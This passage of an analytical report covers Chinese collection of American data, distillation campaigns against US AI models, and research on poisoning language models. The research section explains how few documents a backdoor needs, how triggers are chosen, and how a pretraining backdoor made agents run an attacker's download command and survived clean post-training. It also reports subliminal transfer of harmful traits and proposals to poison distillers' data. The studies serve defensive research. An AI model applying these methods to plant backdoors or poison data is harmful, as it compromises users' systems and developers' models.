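The security agreement did not prevent much. In 2024 TuSimple settled with CFIUS without admitting fault, which also closed an inquiry into possible transfers of intellectual property. CFIUS's public list of penalties describes an unnamed company that paid $8.5 million that year after its majority shareholders removed every independent director, leaving nobody to oversee compliance. The description fits TuSimple, although Hawley (2025), a US senator who asked the Justice Department to investigate the company, gives the amount as $6 million. Law4Startups' *TuSimple lessons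 to be learnt* says CFIUS found that the data sharing did not technically breach the agreement. If so, TuSimple's engineers could send Foton the data it wanted without breaching an agreement meant to protect American technology.

Reporters have seen hundreds of pages of company correspondence, so the transfers are well established. Nobody has shown publicly that the Chinese state ordered them or that a Chinese company trained a model on the data.

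### Cars, drones and medical research

Chinese companies have also collected their own driving data in the United States. Fortune (2024) found that US officials were not monitoring what Chinese self-driving cars recorded during tests on American streets. "There's no one in charge," said Craig Singleton of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank. The Commerce Department has since barred Chinese and Russian self-driving software from new connected cars, starting with the 2027 model year. Camera drones raise a similar problem on a smaller scale, since the maker can learn from the footage only if the drone or its app uploads it.

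China had the same worry about Tesla and acted on it earlier. According to the 21st Century China Center, Tesla had to store its data inside China, and its cars still could not enter military bases and some other government sites. In 2024 the company agreed to anonymise the faces and licence plates its cars recorded. Anonymised video can still help train a driving system, so these measures do more to protect people and secret sites than to keep the data from being used for AI.

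China gets access to American health data through research collaborations, commercial deals and clinical trials, often lawfully and to both sides' benefit, according to testimony to the commission by You (2026), a biotechnology consultant and former US official. For example, a laboratory that sequences samples for a foreign hospital necessarily sees the results. The same testimony suggests that trial outcomes and manufacturing records may now be more useful than genetic sequences. A model needs data on which patients recovered as well as on their genes.

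Developers train medical models on such records, but it is hard to say what American data has added to Chinese models. Lin reports that US intelligence agencies believe Beijing regards genetic data as a strategic resource and is tightening its control of gene banks. China also runs many clinical trials, which give it a growing domestic supply of data.

In robotics, the Chinese state openly pays for training data. By December 2025 it had announced more than 40 robot data-collection centres and opened about two dozen, according to Cory. At one in Hubei province, people operate nearly 100 humanoid robots that fold clothes, iron and wipe tables hundreds of times a day. Robots learn from recordings of this work. Few such recordings exist on the web, but China can make its own without taking anything from a rival.

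### China's export rules and its warnings about foreign collectors

China controls outgoing data more broadly than the United States does, because its rules apply to transfers to any country, while the Data Security Program covers only six. According to Cory, a company must pass a government security assessment before sending abroad personal data on more than a million people, or any amount of what regulators call "important data". For smaller amounts of personal data, it can file a standard contract or get a certificate, and it can often send non-sensitive data on fewer than 100,000 people without either. Free-trade zones may let companies export anything not on a list of exceptions.

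"Important data" has no precise national definition, so regulators can decide after the fact that a commercial dataset was important. They also enforce the personal data rules against foreign companies. In September 2025 they penalised Dior for sending personal information to its French parent without approval.

Incoming data faces no such barrier. Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with intelligence work, and Cory says no independent court can review the state's demands. A Chinese shopping or ride-hailing app could therefore collect data abroad for its own purposes and later have to hand it over. Cory argues that varied foreign data also helps Chinese companies train language models and recommendation systems. This is likely true of recommendation systems, which companies routinely build from their users' behaviour. Cory concedes that it is impossible to tell from public evidence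 whether Beijing wants Chinese companies to expand abroad in order to gather data, or merely benefits when they do.

China's Ministry of State Security warns citizens that foreigners are buying and collecting data from Chinese people. The Jamestown Foundation's *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness* reviews the ministry's 2025 posts on the messaging app WeChat. In one, a foreign spy meets a Chinese researcher on a tour of a foreign university, offers paid consulting work and eventually buys large amounts of classified data. In another, a travel blogger offers to pay a student in Tibet to film places that turn out to be next to military sites. The ministry says the blogger had approached more than 100 people.

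US prosecutors describe a very similar method. In *DOJ shutters alleged China-linked operation targeting current and former feds*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that prosecutors seized websites that posed as consulting companies and offered to pay people with national security expertise for research. Both governments have an interest in making their citizens suspicious, and the ministry's stories omit the details an outsider would need to check them. But the technique is cheap and plausible, and would work just as well on an engineer who knows how a laboratory selects its training data.

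## Do Chinese developers train on rivals' model outputs, and is the state involved?

A developer can also get training data from a rival without approaching its staff, by asking the rival's model questions and keeping the answers. Chinese developers do this with American models, and some have described it in their own papers. American companies and officials say Chinese laboratories also do it secretly and on a huge scale. That claim is harder to check, and the Chinese state's role is even harder to determine.

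### How answers become training data

Distillation lets a developer use a strong "teacher" model to train its own "student" model without needing the teacher's weights. The developer sends the teacher many questions, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to produce the good ones.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents, gives several examples. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described picking about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a model made by the technology group Alibaba. In April 2025, Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other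 than Chinese for its smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly.

Besides collecting a teacher model's answers, a developer can have it write practice tasks, grade the student model's attempts, or write out its reasoning step by step so that the student can also learn how to reach an answer.

Training one model on another's outputs, known as distillation, is common. Toner (2026), in testimony to the US Senate, cites a 2015 paper on the technique. Anthropic notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that AI laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Americans also distil Chinese models. According to the investment firm Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, Western laboratories use Chinese models as teachers and as sources of synthetic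 training data. They can do so openly because Chinese companies publish many of their best models for anyone to download.

### What makes a campaign covert

OpenAI's terms restrict customers from using its models' outputs to build competing models, and Anthropic's terms forbid it without permission. Anthropic also doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. A Chinese laboratory that wants to collect a lot of Claude's answers therefore has to hide its identity and location.

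Chinese developers that train on rivals' model outputs usually get them through resellers, who run large pools of accounts under false identities and spread customers' requests across them. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers.

In April 2026, the House Select Committee on the CCP, a US congressional panel that investigates competition with China, described the market for resold access to AI models. One reseller listed Alibaba, Tencent and two leading Chinese universities as customers and advertised its service for "model distillation training". Another handled more than $1 million of model usage a day. On the shopping site Taobao, top listings for resold access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

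Most of those Taobao buyers probably just wanted a chatbot or a coding assistant, so buying from a reseller is not in itself evidence of distillation. Anthropic instead looks for patterns such as tens of thousands of nearly identical prompts from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

### Anthropic's figures

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is a prompt and the model's reply. The company has since made larger accusations against Alibaba:

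| Disclosed in 2026 | Company accused | Exchanges | Main targets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers |
| February | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools and computers |
| February | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, use of tools |
| June | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Advanced capabilities generally |
| September | Alibaba | 151 million | Step-by-step reasoning |

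DeepSeek is the Chinese developer best known abroad, but it accounts for less than 1% of the February total.

The June figure comes from a letter Anthropic sent to the Senate, which Reuters saw and Euronext carried. In it, Anthropic said that operators affiliated with Alibaba had used almost 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The figure averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, no more than a busy programmer might make. This helps explain why such campaigns are hard to detect by checking accounts individually.

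According to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic in September accused seven laboratories, including the phone maker Xiaomi, of distilling Claude. Some had allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from resellers, or secretly passed their own customers' requests to Claude and kept the replies. The two Alibaba figures may overlap, so adding them could count some activity twice.

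If each exchange yielded 1,000 tokens of usable text, the February campaigns would have produced about 16 billion tokens and the largest Alibaba campaign about 150 billion. Olmo 3 used 45 billion tokens for post-training and 5.9 trillion for pretraining. Campaigns of this size could therefore supply all of a model's post-training data, but only a few per cent of its pretraining data.

Anthropic says it identified each company it accused in February with high confidence, using internet addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers. The case against MiniMax seems strongest, because Anthropic watched that campaign as it happened. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

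Outsiders can't inspect the underlying records, so these remain allegations by Anthropic, the affected company. Anthropic also has a political interest in them, because it supports US export controls on chips and argues that people who see Chinese laboratories' progress as a failure of those controls are overlooking distillation. But other companies have complained too. OpenAI told the House committee that most of the hostile distillation it saw appeared to come from China, and some from Russia. Google reported one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini models, and said such attacks were not limited to China.

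### The advisory of September 2026

The US government adopted much of this account on September 8, 2026, in NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It is a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. They accuse six companies of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024:

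| Company | Dates given | US models named |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | From late 2024 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Moonshot AI | From mid-2025 | Claude, Gemini, GPT, Grok |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Claude, GPT |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude, Gemini |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude, GPT |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Claude, GPT |

The agencies name the models they say each company used, but they are not always careful. They say that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but then the agencies' dates are wrong. The agencies also list GPT-oss-20b among the models Moonshot distilled, although OpenAI lets anyone download and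 build on that model. These slips make the details less reliable, but they don't undermine the main accusation, which matches what three American developers say about their own systems.

### Awareness and direction

The agencies write that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", but they do not say that Beijing ordered the campaigns, paid for them or received the results.

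By September 2026 the Chinese government knew of the accusations. Anthropic had published its own in February, and US Commerce Department officials had raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu in July. The agencies presumably mean that officials knew what the companies were doing before then. But a regulator who knows that a company is breaking an American firm's terms of service is far less involved than an intelligence officer who tells the company which skills to copy.

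The House committee goes further and calls the conduct "state-adjacent, and strategically directed". It cites the resellers' use of China Telecom and China Unicom to carry their traffic, and a Chinese law that obliges companies to cooperate with intelligence work. The use of these carriers proves little, because they are two of the state-owned carriers that nearly everyone in China relies on. The legal obligation shows only that the state could demand the data.

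AsiaOne reports that Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation, mainly to make AI cheaper and easier to use in manufacturing, but do not instruct companies to distil American models. A factory that wants a small model to inspect welds, for example, can distil a Chinese one. The House committee's own notes quote a 2026 plan for AI in manufacturing that calls for "small models for specific industrial scenarios", which fits the more innocent reading that the state is promoting distillation for industrial use.

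The conduct of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is some evidence that the Chinese state does not direct developers to distill rivals' models. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If Beijing had told the industry to copy American models, ByteDance, as one of China's largest AI developers, would have had trouble opting out.

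The case that the government tolerates the practice is stronger. It blocks American AI services and closely polices the domestic internet, so it could probably shut down resellers that advertise openly on Taobao. According to a US official, Chinese regulators said in Chengdu that they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but they promised nothing concrete. Beijing also loses little by tolerating the practice, since distillation isn't illegal in itself and the companies that lose out are foreign.

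Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from forbidden topics. DeepSeek would want such answers because Chinese rules restrict what its models may say. If Anthropic is right, government policy shaped what the company collected, even if no one ordered the collection.

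### What China says

The day after the advisory, China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, accused the United States of double standards and threatened countermeasures if it acted against Chinese companies. The ministry had said in July that many American companies distil Chinese models too, according to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*. The accused companies have said less. Alibaba did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about Anthropic's June letter and did not respond to the November investigation.

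The ministry is right that distillation is normal and that Americans do it. But in Xinhua's report the spokesperson did not mention false accounts or resellers, which are what the American companies mainly object to. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* treats evading access controls as different from collecting public web pages, though less different than the US government implies. It also notes that Chinese models have undercut American ones on price for two years, so calling that advantage theft helps American sellers.

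### How much distillation contributes

A US official told Reuters that Washington regards industrial-scale distillation as the main reason Chinese models have closed much of the gap with American ones. The three agencies call it the core of the six companies' strategy, based on the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. That inference is shaky, because the amount of data a company collects is a poor guide to how much the data improved its model. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations told Reuters that distillation was only one factor, along with engineering, algorithms, other data and model design, but neither side offered measurements.

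The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for training its V3 model, because it leaves out the data DeepSeek got through distillation. They are right that it is not the full cost, but buying the outputs would not have added much. In 2025, Anthropic charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude Sonnet 4, so ten billion tokens would have cost $150,000. The larger omission is what American companies spent building the teacher models, which distillers do not have to repay.

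American defences against distillation have since provided a rough test of whether Chinese developers depend on it. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), published in October, cites early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers collect from Claude by around 90 to 99%. Developers that depended on that data should have slowed down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.AI missed its November target for a new flagship model, GLM-5.5, and that a person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

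Z.AI still released GLM-5.4, an improvement on an existing model, on November 23, and said a new design let it match models roughly three or four times its size. Its rival Moonshot seems more worried about computing power. It expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to data centres abroad. One delayed model and a few anonymous sources are thin evidence, but they suggest that distillation is an important way for these companies to improve their models, though not the only one.

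### The American response

Congress and the White House both acted in April 2026. On April 15, members introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, listed as H.R. 8283 in The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*. Lohn thinks the bill may be too weak to live up to its title, but could help make such distillation explicitly illegal, since existing laws on hacking, copyright and economic espionage may not do so. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

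On April 23, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief science and technology adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese, of "industrial-scale" campaigns and promised to share intelligence with American developers. The State Department then sent its missions a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar. The cable was meant partly to warn about the risks of using distilled models.

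The US government has had trouble finding a suitable penalty. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune that export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation as of June. In July, after Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the White House accused the company of copying Anthropic's Fable model, and officials threatened sanctions. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Kratsios defended "legitimate" distillation in the same statement, since American companies rely on the technique and on freely available models.

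The House committee wants the Commerce Department to consider putting DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List, which restricts what American companies may export to the firms on it. The record of Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, suggests that listing them would do little to stop distillation. Z.AI has been on the list since January 2025, and the three agencies say it still extracted billions of tokens by mid-2026. A Commerce rule that took effect on November 19 may hinder Chinese companies more. It requires licences for large amounts of advanced American computing power in overseas data centres. Chinese companies need that computing power to train on any data, including distilled data.

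OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about suspected distillers through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, according to a commentary published by Fudan University. Toner told the Senate in April that companies had had mixed success in detecting misuse, because stricter checks make their products harder for honest customers to use. The checks appear to have improved a lot since then, based on Anthropic's October figures.

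### Misleading answers as a defence

A developer that suspects a customer of distilling its model can block the account, but a reseller will soon open another. The developer can instead keep answering but make the answers less useful as training data. The three agencies recommend this, advising American companies to "subtly alter responses" to suspected distillers so that the distillers gain less from their campaigns.

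Anthropic may already have tried to poison models that copy its own. The source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, leaked in March 2026, and Lohn told the US-China commission that the code contained a subroutine Anthropic was using "to poison models that try to copy their product". Lohn does not explain how the subroutine worked or whether it damaged any models. In February, Anthropic had said only that it was developing safeguards to make Claude's outputs less useful for illicit distillation without making the product worse for legitimate customers.

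Whether this counts as data poisoning depends on what the company changes. If it hides the model's reasoning and gives only the final answer, it is withholding data, and what the distiller does get is still sound. Inserting errors or false details so that a model trained on them performs worse is data poisoning in the ordinary sense, though the distiller's bad behaviour may justify it. Planting a hidden behaviour in the copy would go further, and nobody has publicly accused an American company of doing that.

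The US government's role deserves the same scrutiny as China's. The three agencies went beyond awareness when they publicly advised companies to alter their answers. The advice wasn't binding, and a company could follow it by giving blander answers rather than false ones. But if a company did poison a Chinese model on this advice, the US government's role would be better documented than the Chinese government's role in distillation.

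Misleading answers can also reach the wrong people. The agencies say that Chinese distillers check the quality of what they collect and look for countermeasures, so a defence has to be subtle to work, and a legitimate customer mistaken for a distiller would also have trouble noticing it. If some Chinese companies pass their own customers' requests to Claude, those customers would get the altered answers directly. The resulting models are also used outside China. Qwen's share of new adaptations of openly available models rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, according to figures that Sequoia Capital cites, and major American companies run Chinese models on their own servers. An American developer that damaged a Chinese model could therefore damage other American companies' software.

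## How does poisoned data change a model?

Whether misleading answers to a distiller, planted web pages or mislabelled images would harm a model depends on how much the model learns from a small amount of bad data. Researchers have created backdoors with a few hundred poisoned documents, but most were simple backdoors in small models. They have needed far more material to change a model's answers about ordinary facts.

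### Why a few bad examples can matter

During training, a developer adjusts the model's weights to reduce its average error over all the examples. One poisoned example in a million barely affects that average. But a model can sometimes learn a rare pattern without getting worse at anything else, and then even a tiny reduction in the average error is enough for training to favour the pattern.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, split the average into a clean part and a poisoned part. In slightly simpler notation:

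L(θ) = (1 − ε) C(θ) + ε P(θ)

- θ (theta) stands for the model's weights.
- C(θ) is the average error on clean examples.
- P(θ) is the average error on poisoned examples. It is low when the model responds as the attacker wants.
- ε (epsilon) is the poisoned share of the data, so 0.001 means one example in a thousand.
- L(θ) is the overall average error, which training tries to reduce.

Suppose ε, the fraction of training examples that are poisoned, is 0.001, and the model's average error is 2 on clean examples and 10 on poisoned ones. The overall average is 2.008. If the model learns the attacker's pattern and its error on poisoned examples also falls to 2, the overall average falls to 2.000. Training will tend to make that small improvement if it doesn't raise the error on clean examples. But if learning the pattern raised the clean error by even 0.01, the overall average would rise to about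 2.010, and training would push the model away from the pattern.

A trigger, such as a strange phrase, lets a model learn the poisoned behavior while barely conflicting with the clean data. If the phrase never occurs in the clean data, the model learns what should follow it only from the poisoned examples. The clean examples still teach the model to behave normally when the phrase is absent.

The small amount of poison a backdoor needs also makes it hard to notice. Under standard assumptions, Halder and colleagues show that a small share ε of poisoned data shifts the weights in proportion to ε but raises the error on clean data only in proportion to ε². Cutting the share tenfold therefore cuts the added error about a hundredfold. When they trained models, the results did not follow this rule exactly, and the added error grew as a non-integer power of ε. They also measured general damage rather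 than backdoors, and used more poison than a backdoor needs.

### Altered labels and altered text

An image classifier learns from labelled pictures to sort new ones into fixed categories, such as "truck" and "tank". An attacker can poison it by altering some of the training pictures and their labels, as in the 2017 patch experiment.

An attacker wants to alter few pictures and keep the trigger faint, but the fewer pictures they alter, the stronger the trigger must be. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) derives this trade-off for a very simple network and tests it on standard collections of small images. If a network can only reweight features it already has, an attacker who poisons a hundredth as many pictures needs a trigger ten times stronger. If the network can also learn new features, the ability that makes modern networks useful, it develops a detector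 for the trigger, which then has to be only about three times stronger.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token rather than a separate label, so the text after the trigger serves as the label. An attacker who writes a document controls both. A backdoor can also cause a wider range of harm in a language model than in a classifier, because the model can produce any text, not just a wrong category from a fixed list. If the model runs as an agent, meaning it carries out tasks by using software, that text can include commands.

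### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned samples an attack needs stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. Until then, researchers who poisoned pretraining data generally assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of it, such as 0.1%. This implied that larger models would be harder to poison, because they train on more text. The paper's team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

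The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found efficient, so the largest trained on 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each model's training data. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, producing 72 models.

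The researchers designed a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and write normally otherwise. They measured this with perplexity, which is low for predictable text and high for random text, and counted an increase of more than 50 after the trigger as success. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at all four model sizes, raising perplexity by more than 200.

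Those 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training data and 0.00016% of the largest's. The largest model had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it.

In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues took a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. Putting many of them in the same training step made each one less effective, so the researchers suspect that the model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to its weights to learn the backdoor. That would help explain why clean text doesn't dilute the poison much, since most of it is unrelated to the trigger. Further training on clean text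 did weaken the backdoor, but slowly.

The study's researchers put their documents directly into the corpus, whereas a real attacker would have to get them through a developer's collection and filtering. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) examines that problem. Anthropic argues that getting documents included is the attacker's main limit, because anyone who could guarantee the inclusion of one poisoned page could make that page longer.

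Souly and colleagues also did not show that their backdoors survive realistic post-training. In a simplified test, a short round of training against the German-language backdoor nearly removed it. They did not try to plant a dangerous behaviour through pretraining either. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that their result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model a complex scheme for stealing data.

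### A corpus ten times larger

Suppose a developer expands its corpus from 260 billion tokens to 2.6 trillion and trains a larger model on it. The following figures use the same average document length as the experiment:

| | 260 billion tokens | 2.6 trillion tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents needed if the number is fixed | 250 | 250 |
| Their share of the corpus | 0.00016% | 0.000016% |
| Documents needed if the share is fixed at 0.1% | About 155,000 | About 1.55 million |

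If a training corpus grows tenfold, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents if the attack depends on their share of the corpus, but no more than before if it depends on their number. The growth might even make the attack easier, since collecting more text probably means accepting it from more sources.

However, the poisoned documents are sparser in the larger corpus, at about one per ten billion tokens compared with about one per billion in the smaller corpus. The number of poisoned documents needed stays fixed only if the model retains what it learned from one until it reaches the next. That held across the experiment's twentyfold range of clean text, but 2.6 trillion tokens is well outside that range, and Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion is even further outside it.

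### A backdoor in an agent

A backdoored agent could give an attacker control of the user's computer, whereas a model that writes gibberish is mostly a nuisance. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted such a backdoor through pretraining data alone.

Researchers trained three models, with 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. Poisoned documents made up 0.1% of the text and linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's website. The researchers then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that runs commands, through a small, three-stage version of the post-training that AI laboratories use.

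The researchers tested two triggers. The first was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent would read it, such as a web page. The second was ordinary text, a company's name in a file path. An intelligence service would probably find the second more useful, because the target's own computers already contain the trigger and the backdoor stays inactive elsewhere.

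After all the post-training, the agents issued the attacker's command in response to this share of triggered requests:

| Model size | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Ordinary trigger, single try | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 tries | Rare trigger, single try |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
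| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The abstract gives a success rate of roughly 92% for the largest model when the attacker gets 32 tries. That is a reasonable measure for an attacker who needs to succeed only once against a widely used agent, but the single-try rate is a better guide to the risk in any one request.

Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the largest model and the ordinary trigger, the backdoor's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after the first stage of post-training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Right after pretraining, the rate was only 30.2%, because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation, and post-training made the backdoor more usable by teaching it that format.

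Ordinary tests would not have revealed the poisoning. When given a standard set of requests for commands without the trigger, the finished agents never issued the attacker's command. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size.

The attack required a lot of poison. To reach 0.1% of the corpus, the team inserted about half a million short documents. In one set of runs with the rare trigger, the largest model's success rate over 32 tries fell from 20.0% at that dose to 1.4% with 2,500 documents. With 250 documents, none of the five runs produced any successes. This does not directly contradict the earlier result, because 250 of these shorter documents contained only about 50,000 tokens instead of 420,000, and the behaviour was more complicated and had to survive post-training. But it does show that 250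 documents is not a general threshold.

Hu and colleagues conclude that the attack gets stronger as models get larger. Their main runs support this, but the runs with less poison do not. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, the attack's success rates over 32 tries were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest. Each figure comes from one run, and the corpora differed in size, so chance may explain the pattern. Even in the main experiment, the middle model's rate with the ordinary trigger ranged from 24% to 84% between repeat runs. The study tested only three small models, which is weak evidence for a trend said to extend to frontier models.

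The style of the poisoned documents also mattered a great deal. Changing it lowered the largest model's rate with the ordinary trigger from 92.7% to 3.2%. An attacker who could not test styles on a similar model might easily choose an ineffective one.

### Poisoning post-training data

The people who write and grade post-training examples can influence a model more directly than people who post web pages. For behaviour tied to a trigger, the number of poisoned examples seems to matter more than their share of the training data.

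Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an openly available model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. Increasing the dataset from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples they needed. They got a similar result when they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model, to switch languages. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples at all three dataset sizes.

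More complicated behaviour takes more poisoned examples. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent to take an extra, unwanted action under a chosen condition. None of its 161 runs succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. Near that threshold, the result depended heavily on chance. Four runs with the same data had success rates from 23% to 99.7%.

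The clean examples in those runs mostly kept the backdoor hidden. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would reveal the attack. An attacker therefore needs enough poisoned examples to plant the behaviour, but not so many that the model misbehaves without the trigger.

Complicated triggers are also harder to learn. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that depended on up to ten phrases appearing together. The more phrases a backdoor required, the more poisoned examples the models needed to learn it. With nine phrases, some runs failed even with 10,000 examples, and with ten, most runs failed. So the number of poisoned examples needed may stay fixed as a dataset grows, but it depends on what the attacker wants the model to learn.

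The experiment closest to a defence use is less convincing than it first appears. Karlsen and Eilertsen (2025), in *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation*, fine-tuned two small language models to sort computer security alerts into malicious and benign. They added about 100 malicious alerts from a fictional user, Alice, labelled "benign". Both poisoned models then dismissed every malicious alert from Alice in the test. The models still scored 82.7% overall, compared with 17–18% before fine-tuning.

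However, about 85% of the alerts in the clean dataset were benign, so a model that dismissed every alert would have scored about as well. The two poisoned models also got exactly the same score, 82.7%. Before fine-tuning, one of them had scored 17.3%, which adds up with 82.7% to exactly 100%, and had never dismissed a malicious alert from Alice. One would expect these figures if that model flagged every alert before fine-tuning and both poisoned models dismissed every alert afterward. If so, the poison produced a useless classifier rather than a good one with a hidden blind spot.

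### Changing facts is harder

A false belief usually has no trigger, and clean data may contradict it. Suppose an attacker wants a model to name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The clean corpus contains many pages that name Canberra, so learning the false answer would raise the clean error C(θ). The poisoned text has to outweigh those pages, so its share of the training data matters again.

In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued the pretraining of language models on plausible false claims. More than 55% of the answers changed from correct to false, without a general collapse in performance. But this required a poisoning ratio of 50% to 100%, which the researchers call "moderate". Even 50% is about 300,000 times the share of poisoned data that made the largest model in the 250-document experiment produce gibberish.

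By the same reasoning, obscure facts should be easier to change. The web has far fewer pages about the reliability of a particular radar component than about Australia's capital, so an attacker might be able to write most of the pages about the component. This inference from how training works is reasonable, but these experiments did not test it.

Labelling false documents as false does little to protect a model trained on them. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), researchers trained models on synthetic documents that contained false claims and clear notices that the documents were false. The models could recognise this when asked directly, but the training still changed their answers. The notices weakened this effect only for the most outlandish claims. This suggests that a developer cannot make a false document safe for training by labelling it. The researchers trained the models on false documents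 deliberately, so the study doesn't show that a few false web pages would have the same effect.

### Traits passed on through innocuous data

A poisoned dataset doesn't have to contain anything visibly false or harmful. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) told a small OpenAI model to love owls and then had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out everything except numbers in the expected format and trained a second copy of the model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. The researchers call this subliminal learning.

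More worrying traits also carried over from one model to another. The team fine-tuned a larger model on insecure computer code, a procedure known to cause harmful behaviour on unrelated subjects. They then trained a copy of the original model on number sequences that the harmful model had generated. The copy gave harmful answers to about 10% of neutral questions, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. Training on the harmful model's worked solutions to school mathematics problems had a similar effect, even after the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of bad behaviour.

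The effect appeared only when the two models were built on the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose two networks start with identical weights, and a small training step changes one of them. If the other is then trained to imitate the first on any data, its weights move in a broadly similar direction. The second network can pick up part of the change even if the data is unrelated to that change.

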